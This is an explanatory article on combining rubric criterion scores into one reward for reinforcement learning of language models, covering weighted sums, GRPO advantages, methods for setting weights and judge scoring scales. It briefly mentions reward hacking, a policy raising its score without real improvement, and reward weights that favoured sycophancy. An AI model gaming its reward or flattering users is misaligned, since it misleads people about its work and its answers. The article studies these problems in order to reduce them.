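# Combining rubric scores into a reward for training language models: fixed weights and alternating optimisation

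## From a graded checklist to a training signal

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a large language model once it has learned to predict text. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. Each response receives a reward, a number that represents its quality, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more likely. Researchers have recently begun to derive these rewards from rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually specific to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks the response against each criterion.

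Grading a response this way yields a reward vector, with one score per criterion or per class of criteria. The standard training algorithms accept only one number per response, so they need a scalarisation, which is any rule that turns the vector into a single number. The usual choice is a weighted average with fixed weights, which are set before training and don't change afterwards.

### Why open-ended answers get rubrics

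In mathematics and programming, ordinary software can supply the reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. The model put its final answer in a set format, and software compared that answer with the known solution and ran the model's code against test cases. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even this reward had two parts, accuracy and format, which the team added with equal weight.

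Writing and advice can't be checked this way. Guo and colleagues found it hard to construct dependable rewards for tasks like writing. A neural reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, can score any text, but it can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without making the improvement the score is meant to measure. The team used its preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training.

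A rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A holistic rubric yields a single overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions. Most training rubrics are close to the atomic end. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has seven items. The two "essential" items require the response to apply the right formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, far less than the 780 that the formula produces. The three "important" items include explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One "optional"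 item concerns interpretation, and one "pitfall" item concerns the risk of overcorrection.

The judge reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, and returns 1 for each criterion it judges to be met and 0 for the rest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on each criterion. On medical prompts, GPT-5 agreed with the panel 92.6% of the time, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini 82.9%, and the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B 61.9%. Nearly all of the small model's errors were criteria it marked as met and the panel marked as unmet. A rubric reward is therefore still a proxy, and the discussion of combining scores that follows assumes the scores are accurate enough to be useful.

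### HealthBench

Researchers now often test rubric rewards on HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. It contains 5,000 health conversations with laypeople or health professionals, each ending in a user message that the model has to answer. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults such as misinformation. It also carries a tag for one of five axes, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, define as follows:

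- Accuracy: the response is factually correct and signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- Completeness: it includes all the essential information.
- Context awareness: it responds to cues such as the user's role or region, and asks for missing details where it should.
- Communication quality: it is clear, well structured and suitably technical for the reader.
- Instruction following: it does what the user asked, in the requested format, without compromising safety.

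The criteria change from prompt to prompt, but the axes stay the same, so a researcher can speak of "the accuracy reward" across a whole dataset.

To score a response, HealthBench adds the points for all the criteria it meets, divides by the total positive points available, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a case in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding and his blood pressure is falling. The assistant's response earned 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation but missed 8 because it gave no specific dose of clotting factor. It also did not tell the user to call for help, so it missed another 10 points and received a separate 10-point penalty. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is clipped to 0.

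HealthBench is also used for training. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 of its conversations and tested on the other 1,000. This split measures how well a policy meets physicians' criteria on new prompts of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence of general medical usefulness.

### The weighted sum

With $c_k$ for the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for that criterion's weight, the standard reward for a response is

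$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and makes a prompt with seven criteria comparable to a prompt with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards are the special case with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", of weight 1. In their version of the formula an essential item counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. The seven weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, and a response that meets the two essential items and nothing else earns 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. (How well such hand-set numbers track real importance is a separate matter.)

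Criteria that describe faults need a separate rule, because negative weights would break the normalisation. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that a good response earns the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the negative criteria, give credit when the fault is absent, and divide by the sum of the absolute weights. Under that rule the haemophilia response would get 7/35, or 0.20, instead of HealthBench's 0. This difference matters more in training than in benchmarking. If the response had also left out the fluids, HealthBench's rule would still give 0, so an algorithm that learns from differences in reward would get no signal to distinguish the two versions.

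Rubrics were already in use for evaluation before *Rubrics as Rewards*, and other groups were working on checklists for preference tuning and safety at about the same time. Gunjal and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics directly as the reward in reinforcement learning for medicine and science, with roughly 20,000 prompts in each field. Stronger OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

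They compared two ways of producing a single number. In explicit aggregation, the judge assesses each criterion separately and the formula above combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric, with its labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Nobody chooses numerical weights in this second mode, so the weighting is left to the judge and no one can see how it is done.

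Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also had a small but consistent advantage over training with a judge that compared the response with a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench answers, so a policy trained on rubrics had more practice with the kind of grading used in that test, which could explain some of the HealthBench gain. This is a weaker explanation for the GPQA-Diamond gain, because those questions have fixed answers.

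The two modes differ both in how the judge grades and in how the grades are combined, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The better result for implicit aggregation therefore does not show that weighted sums are the weaker way to combine grades. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed sums potentially brittle but easier to interpret and control, and leave the choice to practitioners. Implicit aggregation also produces no reward vector, so any method that works on individual criteria has to start from an explicit verdict on each one.

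### From rewards to updates

The algorithm in all of these rubric experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the same one that trained DeepSeek-R1. For every prompt the policy samples several responses, the rollout group; both Guo and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. GRPO then scores each response against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

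$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ responses in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage means that the response did better than the group's average, and the update makes the policy more likely to write it again. A negative advantage makes the response less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push, although GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

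Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe some consequences of the formula, using a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a correct dose and the polite opening sentence before it get equal credit. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so GRPO can only favour some responses at the expense of others. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

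That last consequence is awkward for rubrics, because two responses can earn the same reward for entirely different reasons.

### Four responses and a tie

An example rubric has three criteria: accuracy (weight 0.5), completeness (0.3) and communication (0.2). The policy samples four responses to one medical question. The first is accurate but incomplete and badly written. The second is complete and well written but inaccurate. The third meets only the communication criterion, and the fourth meets only the completeness criterion.

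| Response | Accuracy (0.5) | Completeness (0.3) | Communication (0.2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| y2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| y3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.35 |
| y4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 |

The weights add up to 1, so each reward is the sum of the weights a response has earned. The rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. These advantages use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does when it defines GRPO. Dividing by one less than that number would shrink the advantages to 0.83, 0.83, −1.17 and −0.50 without changing their signs or order.

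The accurate but thin answer gets the same reward as the complete, well-written but wrong one, so GRPO gives them identical advantages and reinforces both. If the group had contained only these two answers, neither would have provided a training signal, even though their scores differ on every criterion in the rubric.

The weights may seem reasonable, since accuracy counts for as much as the other two criteria together. The responses tie because the second fails on accuracy but earns all the other points. A weighted sum always allows this kind of compensation unless one weight exceeds all the others combined. If the weight on accuracy is above 0.5, y1 wins. If it is below 0.4, y1 scores below the group mean, however the remaining weight is divided between completeness and communication. Training would then make y1 less likely, even though it is the only response in the group that got the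 medicine right. *GDEPO* (2026) notes more generally that a correct response can receive a negative advantage when the reward adds correctness to other terms.

Communication has a positive weight, but the two well-written responses have advantages of 0.96 and −1.35, which add up to −0.39. On balance, this update pushes the policy away from good writing, because good writing happened to go with wrong answers in this group. A criterion's effective weight, which is its influence on the update, can therefore differ from its stated weight even in sign.

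One could choose other weights, change the formula, combine the criteria later in the algorithm, or train on one class of criteria at a time, as Lan and colleagues propose, to avoid summing across classes. Each option treats y1 and y2 differently. Which rule should turn such vectors into updates?

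## Who sets fixed weights and how well they match importance

The least disruptive solution is to keep the weighted sum and choose better weights. Research teams get weights from experts, importance labels, a language model or preference data, or they weight all criteria equally.

### Where the weights come from

Physicians set the points in HealthBench. Expert points bring specialist knowledge into the reward, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as costly and difficult to scale. Experts also have to put very different merits on one numerical scale, and dividing by the total positive points makes the value of a point vary between prompts. Eight points are 32% of the 25 positive points in the haemophilia conversation, but would be 16% in a rubric with 50.

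Labels are easier to assign. The models that wrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues gave every item both a number and a category, and the researchers used the categories because they were simpler to implement and interpret. But someone still has to turn the categories into numbers. At 0.7 each, two important items outweigh one essential item at 1.0. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that fails both essential items and meets the other five earns 3.3/5.3, or 0.62, while a response that meets only the essential items earns 0.38. An answer with the wrong dose might also fail the item on overcorrection, but it would still earn 0.45. (Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, add a gate so that extras can't make up for essential failures.)

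A language model can also write the weights, in a single call per prompt. Yang and colleagues are sceptical of this, citing earlier findings that models' numerical ratings are inconsistent and anchored by their previous judgements. Training can help. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generator that reads a dialogue and writes a rubric with a weight for each dimension of support. The generator earns one reward when its rubric favours the response that people preferred, and another when the weights match the support strategies in that response. The dimension with the most strategies should get the highest weight. This second reward depends only on the order of the weights, not their values.

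Uniform weights take no effort to set, but they aren't neutral, because each topic's share of the reward depends on how many items the rubric's writer split it into. With four items on style and one on correctness, style gets 80% of the reward. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the question asks for the capital of France, and a response that correctly names Paris loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. In their other example, a less informative answer wins because its one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

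Weights can be fitted to preference data instead of guessed. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave into 329 rubric items. A language model scored candidate responses on these items and also ranked the responses, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict the rankings. They used only 89 items, because many of the others rarely applied to the prompts and so gave little information about what their weights should be. Prompt-specific rubrics have the same problem, because a criterion such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" may occur only once in the dataset. The method also assumes that the rankings are worth imitating. In this study, the weights describe the preferences of the language model that produced the rankings.

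### Criteria with negative weights

The formula of Gunjal and colleagues accepts negative weights, but because it divides by the total weight, it can then rank responses backwards. Suppose a rubric gives +5 for the right dose and −10 for misinformation, so the total weight is −5. A response with the right dose and no misinformation scores 5/−5 = −1, while a response with misinformation and without the right dose scores −10/−5 = 2. Phrasing pitfalls positively, as Gunjal and colleagues do, avoids this by keeping every weight above zero.

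Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, work with the size of each weight instead. They calculate the score that a response keeps if it fails criterion $i$ and satisfies everything else as

$$1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The denominator is the same as in the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues. In the example it is 15, so misinformation lowers the score by 10/15 and a missing dose lowers it by 5/15. Rewriting the fault as "avoids misinformation" with a weight of +10 gives the same deductions under the formula of Gunjal and colleagues, but the judge then has to decide whether the response avoids misinformation rather than whether it contains any.

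Both approaches also reward a response for faults it doesn't commit. An empty answer contains no misinformation, so it would earn 10/15, or 0.67. This credit doesn't change how responses to the same prompt compare, because the positive phrasing adds the same constant to each response's total of signed points, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the denominator cancels too. Otherwise, the denominator still affects how strongly one prompt counts relative to another.

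### What a shift of 0.05 does

In the four-response example, the accurate but thin answer y1 and the complete, well-written but wrong answer y2 tied at 0.5. A different rubric author might think completeness deserves slightly more weight and move 0.05 to it from accuracy. The table compares that choice with the original weights and the opposite shift.

| Accuracy / completeness / communication | Reward of y1 | Reward of y2 | Advantage of y1 | Advantage of y2 |
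|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.26 |

With the weights in the last row, the wrong answer has 2.6 times the advantage of the accurate one. All three rows rank accuracy first, completeness second and communication third, so people could agree on the order of importance and still train the policy towards different answers. It would be hard to justify choosing 0.50 over 0.45.

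Errors in the weights can do only limited damage. The difference in reward between two responses is $\sum_k w_k (c_{ik} - c_{jk})$, where each $c_{ik} - c_{jk}$ is −1, 0 or 1. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one criterion to another therefore changes the difference by at most $2\delta$. For example, a shift of 0.05 can't reverse the order of two responses whose rewards differ by more than 0.10. Precise weights matter most when a group contains responses that have similar rewards but meet different criteria.

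### Do expert weights track importance?

A rubric can have only sensible criteria and still weight them absurdly. Aich and colleagues give the example of a memo that has to recommend whether to freeze a project for external review. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, one reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can get 15 out of 16.

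To find out how common such problems are, the researchers examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. The researchers compared the weights in each rubric with the votes of five AI-generated expert personas. GPT-5.5 generated a one-line profile for each persona from the task's instructions. For a task on emergency heart care, for example, the personas included an interventional cardiologist and a protocol compliance officer. Each persona then labelled every criterion essential or not essential.

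The votes give each criterion a content validity ratio, a statistic from educational and personnel testing:

$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of "essential" votes and $N$ the size of the panel. With five voters, the ratio is 1 if all of them call the criterion essential, 0.6 if four do, and −1 if none do. Aich and colleagues then calculated three statistics for each rubric:

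- Ordering calibration is the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the criteria's content validity ratios. It is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly and negative when heavier criteria tend to have fewer "essential" votes.
- Core weight share is the fraction of the total weight on criteria that a majority of the panel called essential.
- Failure score retention is the highest score that a response can keep after failing exactly one of those core criteria.

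Twelve rubrics had the same ratio for every criterion, so there was no order to compare. Among the other 48, the mean rank correlation was +0.195, which is weak but clearly above zero (p < 0.001). The correlation was negative in 10 rubrics. Across all 60, core weight share averaged 0.835 and failure score retention averaged 0.950.

The average core share and average retention are less informative than they look. If the panel called most of the criteria essential, even uniform weights would give a high core share. Retention depends on the number of criteria in the rubric. For example, a rubric with 20 equally weighted core criteria has a retention of 0.95.

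To check that the statistics respond to bad weights, the researchers took 35 rubrics and moved about a quarter of the total weight from core to other criteria. The mean rank correlation fell from +0.19 to −0.52, and the core criteria's share of the weight fell from 0.72 to 0.47. Of 17 other quality measures run on the altered rubrics, only the one that uses the weights detected the change, so a team that reviews only the wording of its criteria would probably miss this kind of error.

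The 10 negative correlations are a reason to inspect those rubrics, but they don't prove that the human experts were wrong. The personas all come from one model and know only the task instructions, while a rubric's author may know which mistakes are serious in practice. The five yes-or-no votes measure agreement that a criterion is essential, which is not quite the same as how important it is. They also allow only six possible ratios, so many criteria will tie. A rank correlation can't distinguish between the three sets of weights in the table above. Aich and colleagues did not train a policy on well-weighted and badly weighted rubrics, though they call this the obvious next experiment.

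### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang and colleagues try to get better weights from a language model by asking it easier questions. In their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, they show the model a prompt, its rubric and two of the criteria, and ask which criterion should count for more. The model answers each question twice, with the order of the criteria swapped the second time. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a ratio of $\alpha$ over the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise the ratio is 1.

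The ratios form a matrix $A$, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, the positive vector $w$ that satisfies $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$, scaled to sum to 1. The weights reproduce the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent with each other, and otherwise approximate them. $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how inconsistent the ratios are. If the inconsistency exceeds a chosen threshold, the model is given its earlier answers and compares every pair again. The new answers replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

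For the four-response example, suppose the model ranks accuracy above completeness and completeness above communication. With $\alpha = 2$ the matrix and weights are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \approx (0.49,\ 0.31,\ 0.20).$$

These weights are close to the hand-set ones, and the wrong answer y2 wins by 0.51 to 0.49. With $\alpha = 3$ the weights are about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and the accurate answer wins easily. The two answers tie at $\alpha \approx 2.06$. The comparisons determine the order of the criteria, but a person still chooses $\alpha$, which controls how much that order affects the weights.

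Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks in which each prompt has two responses and a label showing which is better. They removed any weights that came with the rubrics and gave every method the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table shows how often the better response got the higher score.

| Benchmark | Uniform | Numbers from a model | Importance labels | Pairwise comparisons |
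|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

Pairwise weights beat uniform weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but beat the best competing method on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which could account for the smallest leads. This tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the method beat the strongest competitor on average over four benchmarks with every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upwards. Since they had removed the original weights, the experiment couldn't test whether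 the method improves on human experts.

Changing the judge affected accuracy much more than changing the weights did. With uniform weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. Pairwise weights added 1.8 points with the first judge and 2.8 with the second. A team with a weak judge would probably do better to replace it before working on the weights.

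Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three small models on real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Pairwise weights beat uniform weights on all 15 combinations of model and test score. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% with uniform weights and 23.5% with pairwise weights. GPT-4.1 both set the pairwise weights and judged the final tests, so some of this advantage may come from favouring the criteria that GPT-4.1 weights most heavily.

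The method needs $K(K-1)$ queries for a rubric with $K$ criteria, or 90 for a rubric with ten, and up to twice that with one round of revision. The queries used about 40,000 input tokens per prompt on RubricBench and 186,000 on the precise-instruction test. They are needed only once per prompt, however many responses the policy later writes. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare the model may not know enough to judge which criteria matter. This is a serious limitation for medical rubrics, where errors in the weights could do the most harm.

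### The case for fixed weights

Anyone can read a fixed weight, question it and change it before training starts, even if its value is hard to justify to the nearest 0.05. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. They added a penalty for it, and the resulting models were much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training data. The same fault would be harder to find in a reward that comes as a single opaque score.

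They also changed weights deliberately. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and more harmful, which at least makes the trade-off visible. The researchers used the weights to select the best of a fixed set of responses and then trained the model to imitate the selected ones, so they did not test the weights against a policy that could learn to exploit loopholes in the score.

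Fixed weights also require little computation, because once they are set, combining the verdicts takes only addition and division. They give training a stable target too. If the prompts, the judge and the weights all stay the same, a rise in average reward means the judge now accepts more of the criteria, or more heavily weighted ones. If the weights adapt during training, the average can also change because the definition of the reward has changed. But a mistaken fixed weight pushes the policy in the same wrong direction at every step until someone notices.

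A criterion's influence on what a policy learns depends on more than its weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that it also depends on how far apart the judge's scores are for responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't, so equal weights can have unequal effects.

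## How the judge's scoring scale changes the weights

If the judge's score rises a lot for good writing and only slightly for a correct dose, good writing counts for more than its weight suggests.

### Gain and effective weight

Fan and colleagues call this rise the reward gain. Let $D_k$ be the judge's score on criterion $k$, and let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is

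$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0],$$

the mean score of the responses that meet the criterion minus the mean score of those that fail it. Every score is then the sum of three parts:

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is the mean score of the failing responses. The residual $\varepsilon_k$ is a response's score minus the mean score of responses with the same $Y_k$.

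Meeting criterion $k$ therefore raises the reward by $w_k \Delta_k$ on average, and this product is the criterion's effective weight. The baseline $a_k$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. (GRPO can change a criterion's influence again, depending on how widely its scores vary within the group.)

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 0.4, while communication has a weight of 0.2 and a gain of 1.0. Both then have an effective weight of 0.2. A gain of 0.4 is plausible. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the pass rate of good responses minus the pass rate of bad ones, so a judge that passes 95% of accurate answers and 55% of inaccurate ones has a gain of 0.4. Lenient judges, like the small model that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, make this kind of error by passing inaccurate answers.

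In the four-response example, if completeness also had a gain of 1.0, the stated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become effective weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. With typical scores from this judge, the accurate answer y1 no longer ties with the complete but wrong answer y2. The advantage is −0.82 for y1, the same as for the response that only communicates well, and 1.63 for y2.

In practice, gains vary a good deal between criteria. With the small open model Mistral-7B as judge, Fan and colleagues found a mean gain of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3 on their raw scoring scale. A criterion one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about 2.5 times the gain of a criterion one standard deviation below it. But they estimated each gain from only four responses, so some of this variation must be sampling noise.

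### Three scales for one judgement

The raw scale comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next word. Fan and colleagues asked the judge whether a response fulfils a criterion, allowed it one word, and calculated

$$D = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

A binary score replaces $D$ with 1 if $D$ is at least zero and with 0 otherwise. A probability score replaces $D$ with the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only options.

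| Raw log-ratio | −1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Binary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the raw scale, a very confident "Yes" can count four times as much as a fairly confident one. The other two scales remove nearly all of that difference. The gains are still unequal, however, because the judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

Fan and colleagues used two datasets to test which scale ranks responses best. The first, PointRubric, comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each of its prompts has two criteria for mandatory constraints, four for general quality, and four responses, including one written to earn full marks and one written to score badly. Fan and colleagues built the second, RubricHub-6, which has 16 criteria and six responses per prompt.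 Their strictest measure, exact accuracy, is the share of prompts for which a response that meets more criteria than another always gets a strictly higher reward. The criteria have equal weights.

| Score | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Probability | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
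| Binary | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |

Binary scores do badly largely because of ties. Six equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only seven different rewards, and exact accuracy counts a tie as an error whenever one response is better. This makes binary scores look worse than they might be in training, where a tie loses information but doesn't push the policy towards the worse response.

Probabilities break most ties, but they did so better than chance on only one of two tests. In *Rubric-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced each verdict with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, this ranked the better response first in 98 of 140 pairs that binary scores had left tied, compared with 63 for random scores. On another test, IFBench, it did so in 68 of 115 tied pairs, compared with 67 for random scores.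 The probabilities also reversed 21 of the 255 pairs that binary scores had ranked correctly and corrected 13 of the 74 ranked wrongly.

A finer scale can't supply information that the judge lacks. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge gave marks from 0 to 100 and used more than 90 different values. Depending on the version of the rubric generator, preferred responses scored 15.9 or 18.7 points higher on average than rejected ones, but 19% or 28% of the marks for rejected responses were still 80 or above. *ConRub-Med* (2026) adds a third verdict instead, because a "no" can't distinguish a missing dose from a wrong one. When all eight responses in a group still have the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs.

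For small judges, probabilities may also be more accurate than written verdicts. Xie and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a weighted accuracy on PointRubric of 52% when it wrote out its verdict and 77% when they compared its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", even though they rounded the result to a binary verdict.

### Where the ranking errors come from

Suppose a judge scores two responses to one prompt on three equally weighted criteria: accuracy, completeness and writing quality. Response $i$ is accurate and complete but badly written. Response $j$ meets only the writing criterion, but the judge is extremely confident that it does.

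| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication | Mean raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| $j$ | −1 | −2 | 9 | 2 |

The judge gets all six verdicts right, and the worse response still wins. Fan and colleagues explain such errors by splitting the difference in reward into three terms. With $K$ criteria, $\bar\Delta$ for their mean gain and $S_i$ for the number of criteria that response $i$ meets,

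$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The base signal is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal and every score were typical. The gain imbalance compares the gains on criteria that only $i$ meets with the gains on criteria that only $j$ meets, and is negative when the latter are larger. The residual contains the noise.

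In the example, the gains are 4, 4 and 11, with a mean of 6.33. The base signal is +2.11, which favours $i$, but the gain imbalance is −3.11. The residual is zero because each criterion has only one response that meets it and one that fails it. The three terms sum to −1, so $j$ wins.

The same pattern appears in the data. With Mistral-7B's raw scores on PointRubric, 99.0% of pairs with a positive imbalance were in the right order, compared with 86.4% of pairs with a negative one. On RubricHub-6 the figures were 97.2% and 75.7%.

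"Right order" here means that the response satisfying more criteria comes first, whichever criteria those are. In this analysis, a judge's large gain on medical accuracy therefore counts as an imbalance, although a physician might welcome it.

### Why equal gains made the ranking worse

Fan and colleagues corrected for differences in scale between criteria by subtracting $a_k$ from every score on criterion $k$ and dividing by $\Delta_k$, so that meeting any criterion added 1 on average. Exact accuracy for Mistral-7B on PointRubric fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. The correction used the datasets' own labels, which nobody would have during ordinary training.

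They explain that dividing by the gain also rescales the residual. Suppose a score is 1 higher than usual by chance. On a criterion with a gain of 20, the correction shrinks this error to 0.05. On a criterion with a gain of 0.5, the error grows to 2, which is as much as a response normally earns for meeting two criteria. The correction removes the imbalance but gives the noisiest criteria more influence.

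Part of the drop may instead come from mixing corrected and uncorrected scores. If every response in a group meets a criterion, or every response fails it, there is no gain to calculate, so the researchers left those scores as they were. Corrected scores, where meeting a criterion is worth 1, were then combined with raw scores that can differ arbitrarily by several units. This affects probabilities less because the uncorrected ones also lie between 0 and 1. For probabilities, the correction lowered exact accuracy by 0.9 to 5.5 points across the two judges and datasets, compared with 2.5 to 15.0 points for raw scores. Equalising gains still seems harmful, but probably less so than the raw-score results suggest.

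Yu and colleagues rescale scores for a different reason. Software checks many of their criteria exactly, for instance by measuring how closely a transcription matches the correct text, but a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. They therefore stretch each criterion's scores within the rollout group before adding them. For example, if all the responses exceed a set threshold, the range becomes 0.5 to 1. Enlarging small differences makes sense when software has measured them exactly, but it is riskier when they come from a judge's varying confidence.

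### Dual-center clipping

Fan and colleagues' own method leaves moderate differences alone and limits extreme ones. They call it dual-center clipping, and it needs no labels. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It pools the raw scores of all responses on all criteria and sorts them.
2. It tries every possible split into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each cluster as its centre.
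3. It adds up the distances from the scores to the centre of their cluster, and keeps the split with the smallest total.
4. It raises any score below the low centre to that centre, and lowers any score above the high centre to that one.
5. It takes the weighted average of the resulting scores for each response.

In the example, the sorted scores are −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 and 9. The best split falls between −1 and 2, so the centres are −2 and 3. Only the 9 changes, to 3. This lowers response $j$'s mean from 2 to 0, so $i$ wins with its mean of 1. The gain imbalance is still negative, at −0.44, but the base signal of 1.44 now outweighs it.

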